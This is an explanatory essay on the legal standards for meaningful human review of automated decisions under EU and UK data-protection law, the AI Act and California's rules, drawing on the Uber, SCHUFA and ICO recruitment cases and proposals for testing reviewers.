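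Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful. If a regulator finds that caseworkers were rubber-stamping refusals, the office has been making automated decisions, and each refusal was unlawful unless an exception applied. The office would also have to explain to claimants how it reached those decisions. In February 2025, Rijo reports, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must argue that before the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

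Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, provided that the organisation tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A British employer therefore has less reason to exaggerate its reviewers' role, because it can admit that a decision is automated and provide these safeguards instead.

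The EU may move in the same direction. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a November 2025 European Commission proposal to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could then automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

### Token gestures and symbolic acts

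The EU's data-protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document by the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes their central requirement that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation's data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks its processing creates, should also record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

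An organisation can write that assessment before anyone has reviewed a case. It describes how review should work, so it can't show whether reviewers follow the description.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud were not automated. Uber had said that a specialist team investigated suspected fraud and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court found, on the facts, that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

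On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about the fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work.

The Uber ruling makes a two-person rule look like much weaker evidence of real review, because two employees who both approve the software's suspicion without investigating will always agree. The court judged whether Uber's account of its reviews was convincing but didn't measure anything, so other companies have to guess how much evidence would have been enough.

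In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, when software flagged suspected fraud or customers' ratings were too low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by France's data-protection authority, CNIL, which had received the drivers' complaint, explains that the finding rested on the "complete absence of human intervention". The AP's deputy chair said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", which leaves open how thorough that review would have had to be. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

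### When a score settles the decision in advance

Review can also be empty because an earlier score has already determined the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract.

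The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency could then withhold its method on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a method it didn't know. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to a benefits office.

The Court set no threshold or test for "draws strongly", although the phrase describes influence, which an organisation can measure. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Like any agreement rate, this doesn't show how many applicants would have been refused without the score. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of low-scoring applicants. If loan officers couldn't see the score, they would still refuse 90% of these applicants at the first bank, because their incomes are too low, but only 40% at the second. The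 score adds 7 percentage points to refusals at the first bank and 57 at the second, so only the second clearly draws strongly on it. A bank that wanted to show it doesn't draw strongly on the score would need blind decisions on a sample of applications, or a comparison of applicants just above and just below its cut-off.

### What Dutch and EU regulators suggest

Most of the AP's consultation document deals with the conditions for real review, and it explains how organisations undermine them. In Poland, for example, a trainer warned job-centre staff not to correct the algorithm's profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The document also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

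The AP suggests ways to find out what reviewers do. An organisation can ask a reviewer to make several decisions before the algorithm provides any input, then compare the two sets of answers. It can mix randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select with those it did, so that reviewers can't assume every case deserves suspicion. It can count how often reviewers reject the output, which the AP calls a starting point for further investigation. The AP also mentions mystery shopping, which here clearly means planting wrong outputs for reviewers to catch.

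The AP warns that monitoring reviewers, which most of these measures involve, may make them less willing to question the algorithm openly. Some organisations that responded to the consultation also doubted they had the power to impose requirements on the outside developers who build their systems, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. For example, a benefits office can't hide the algorithm's flags on a sample of claims if its supplier's software always displays them.

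Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final version of the whitepaper to 23 July 2025. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority presents the whitepaper as practical help for organisations that want to set up human intervention. The whitepaper creates no new legal duty to test reviewers.

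The AP has been firmer with the Dutch tax authority, which uses software to select people for checks. In a letter of August 2025, the AP asked for a plan to ensure that people selected as a risk would face significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention, and that the selection would not automatically have other significant effects. If a flag immediately delays a refund, for instance, a careful review two months later is too late to prevent the delay.

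The EDPS comes closer to a performance standard in a 2025 paper that was not meant as legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. If software is right on 95% of claims and a caseworker who is right on 90% simply replaces its judgment with their own, the caseworker provides no meaningful oversight under that definition, however independent they are. Under the GDPR guidelines, the test would instead be whether the caseworker had the authority and competence to decide and considered the relevant data.

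In May 2026 the EDPS turned its paper into a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The list includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support, and regular "anomaly injections" (planted errors) with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, more than one person should check the output independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements. Auditors should sample the decision logs, perhaps 10% of them, and include both positive and negative outcomes.

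The EDPS checklist contains the fullest set of performance measures in any of the official texts, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal compliance tool. Ticking every box is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the law. The checklist also recommends override frequency and error detection as performance indicators for oversight. These are useful to managers as long as they don't become quotas.

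The EDPS also treats frequent intervention as a fault in the system. If software needs constant correction to avoid harm, the institution should not deploy it until it has dealt with the risk. A high override rate may therefore prove both that review is real and that the office should stop using the software.

### The candidates marked red

Under the ICO's draft guidance on the UK's new Article 22A, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. Entering the data or designing the software doesn't count as involvement in the decision.

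These criteria apply to every decision the organisation makes about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Blind second readings of 5% of claims can give an office strong evidence about how its caseworkers work, but they can't make up for missing reviews of the other 95%.

The ICO also expects organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. A record that a caseworker clicked "confirm" would show who was involved but very little about how they reviewed the decision.

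The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. *AI and recruitment*, by the London law firm Edwin Coe, said the final version was expected later in the year. The ICO plans to follow it with a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The ICO also reported its findings on recruitment on the day it published the draft. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. These employers used software that analyses written applications or skills tests and gives each candidate a "fit" score, weighted by how much the recruiter values qualities such as adaptability.

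Most of the employers believed the software only supported their decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then manually chose who would advance. In the report chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concludes that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

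The ICO illustrates this with a manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions.

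This employer met most of the conditions. The manager had the training, the authority to change a result, and access to the evidence, but probably lacked time. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software marks 250 of them red. Spending five minutes on each red application would take almost 21 hours, which is the work the employer bought the software to avoid, while a five-second glance at each would take about 21 minutes.

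The case also shows that the same manager can provide meaningful review for one candidate and none for another in the same competition. An overall override rate or average review time would hide this difference. The employer would need separate figures for each colour, and ideally a sample of red applications that a second manager reads without seeing the colour. If the second manager would interview 10% of the sample, a manager who read all 250 rejected applications would probably have interviewed about 25 of the candidates.

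The findings don't show how common this is across the economy, because 30 employers are a small group and the chapter doesn't include a count of rejections that went unread. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals had automated rejections entirely.

The ICO says employers can now either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. It also says companies that develop recruitment software must reconsider how they design and market it. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* adds that the ICO expects employers to test regularly for bias and review the results monthly, so recruitment is one area where the regulator asks for measured outcomes. But those tests compare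 outcomes across groups of candidates, so an employer could pass them even if its managers read nothing about the candidates.

### A loophole for anyone who presses a button

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects that the ICO's draft covers too little. EPIC (2026) fears a "massive loophole" if the safeguards don't apply when a person acts solely on the software's conclusion. An organisation could then have someone press a button while the software makes every meaningful choice.

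The draft already addresses this in principle. It treats pressing a button as a token gesture, and the ICO classed the red candidates' rejections as automated even though a manager had clicked on each one. In practice, though, each organisation judges for itself whether its review is meaningful, and most of the employers the ICO spoke to misjudged this until a regulator looked. A rejected candidate can't see the dashboard and receives the same email whether or not the manager read the application. If the employer believes its review is meaningful, it won't tell the candidate about the right to contest an automated decision. Many people wouldn't think to ask, since almost 40% of those in a Dutch survey that PPC Land describes didn't know they could insist on human intervention.

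EPIC also thinks the ICO underestimates the burden of challenging a decision. People have to gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support, and a successful challenge is little use to a job candidate if the employer has already hired someone else. This is a reason to put the effort into the first review, before the decision takes effect.

EPIC also argues that a human reviewer can be asked to explain their reasoning. This argument is weaker because a hiring manager could sincerely give reasons that came from the software, as many of the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment did.

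### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

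Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Training about the bias only partly helped Skitka's students, and wrong advice still misled the physicians trained in AI in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. A developer could satisfy this part of the Act with a warning in the manual, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether the warning works.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

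The Act's word "separately" could mean that the second person doesn't know what the first concluded, but the Act doesn't spell this out. It also doesn't require either person to work without seeing the software's match score. Its preamble suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs may be enough. In the Mayfield case, such a log would have shown only that several examiners had confirmed the match. A police force that wanted an independent check would have to go beyond what the Act requires, by hiding the first verdict and mixing known non-matches into the second person's queue.

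These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, benefits and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance, explain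 the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

The second requirement is something the reviewer must do in each case. A manager who glances at a red label and rejects the candidate has not analysed anything, so California would probably agree with the ICO about that manager. The meaning of "relevant" will be harder to settle, and the lawsuit over Cigna's claim refusals already depends on a similar disagreement about what its doctors had to read.

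Read literally, the definition also excludes blind review, the most independent form, because a caseworker who never sees the software's answer cannot review and analyse it. A court would be unlikely to hold that the software had replaced that caseworker, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to show reviewers the score. Decide-first review avoids the problem because the reviewer records a judgment before examining the output.

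### What an organisation would have to produce

The official texts differ more in the evidence they call for than in how they define meaningful review:

| Text | Legal force | Evidence about the review | Blind review or tests of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Regulators' reading of binding law | Impact assessment recording the degree and stage of human involvement | Neither |
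| Dutch consultation document | Advice | Written policy, override counts, complaints | Suggests deciding before the algorithm and planting errors |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary, for EU institutions | Logs of decisions and overrides, workload limits, test results | Lists decisions without the system, independent second checks and planted errors |
| UK draft guidance | Draft reading of binding law | Record of how a person was involved in each decision | Neither is among its criteria; older ICO advice offers mystery shopping as an option |
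| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | For biometric matches, a log of who verified them | Two separate verifications, not expressly blind |
| California's rules | Binding from 2027 | Proof that the reviewer meets the three requirements | Neither |

None of the binding rules requires organisations to use blind review or to test whether their reviewers catch errors. The two texts that recommend such tests are voluntary.

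An office could still use the tests to defend itself. If a single refusal were contested, its best evidence would be a locked, timestamped entry showing that the caseworker gave reasons based on the file before the flag appeared. A judge could compare those reasons with the employer's letter. If the whole system were challenged, the office would need catch rates, false-alarm rates and flip rates, since one well-documented claim is weak evidence of how the others were reviewed.

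Testing carries a legal risk that the rules do nothing to reduce. If an office plants 200 errors and its caseworkers catch 80, it has written proof that review often fails, and a claimant's lawyer may obtain it. An office that never tests can produce its training records, its written policy and a statement that caseworkers are free to overrule the software. After the Amsterdam ruling, it can't be sure a court will accept this evidence, but a regulator that checks only whether the conditions for real review are in place might.
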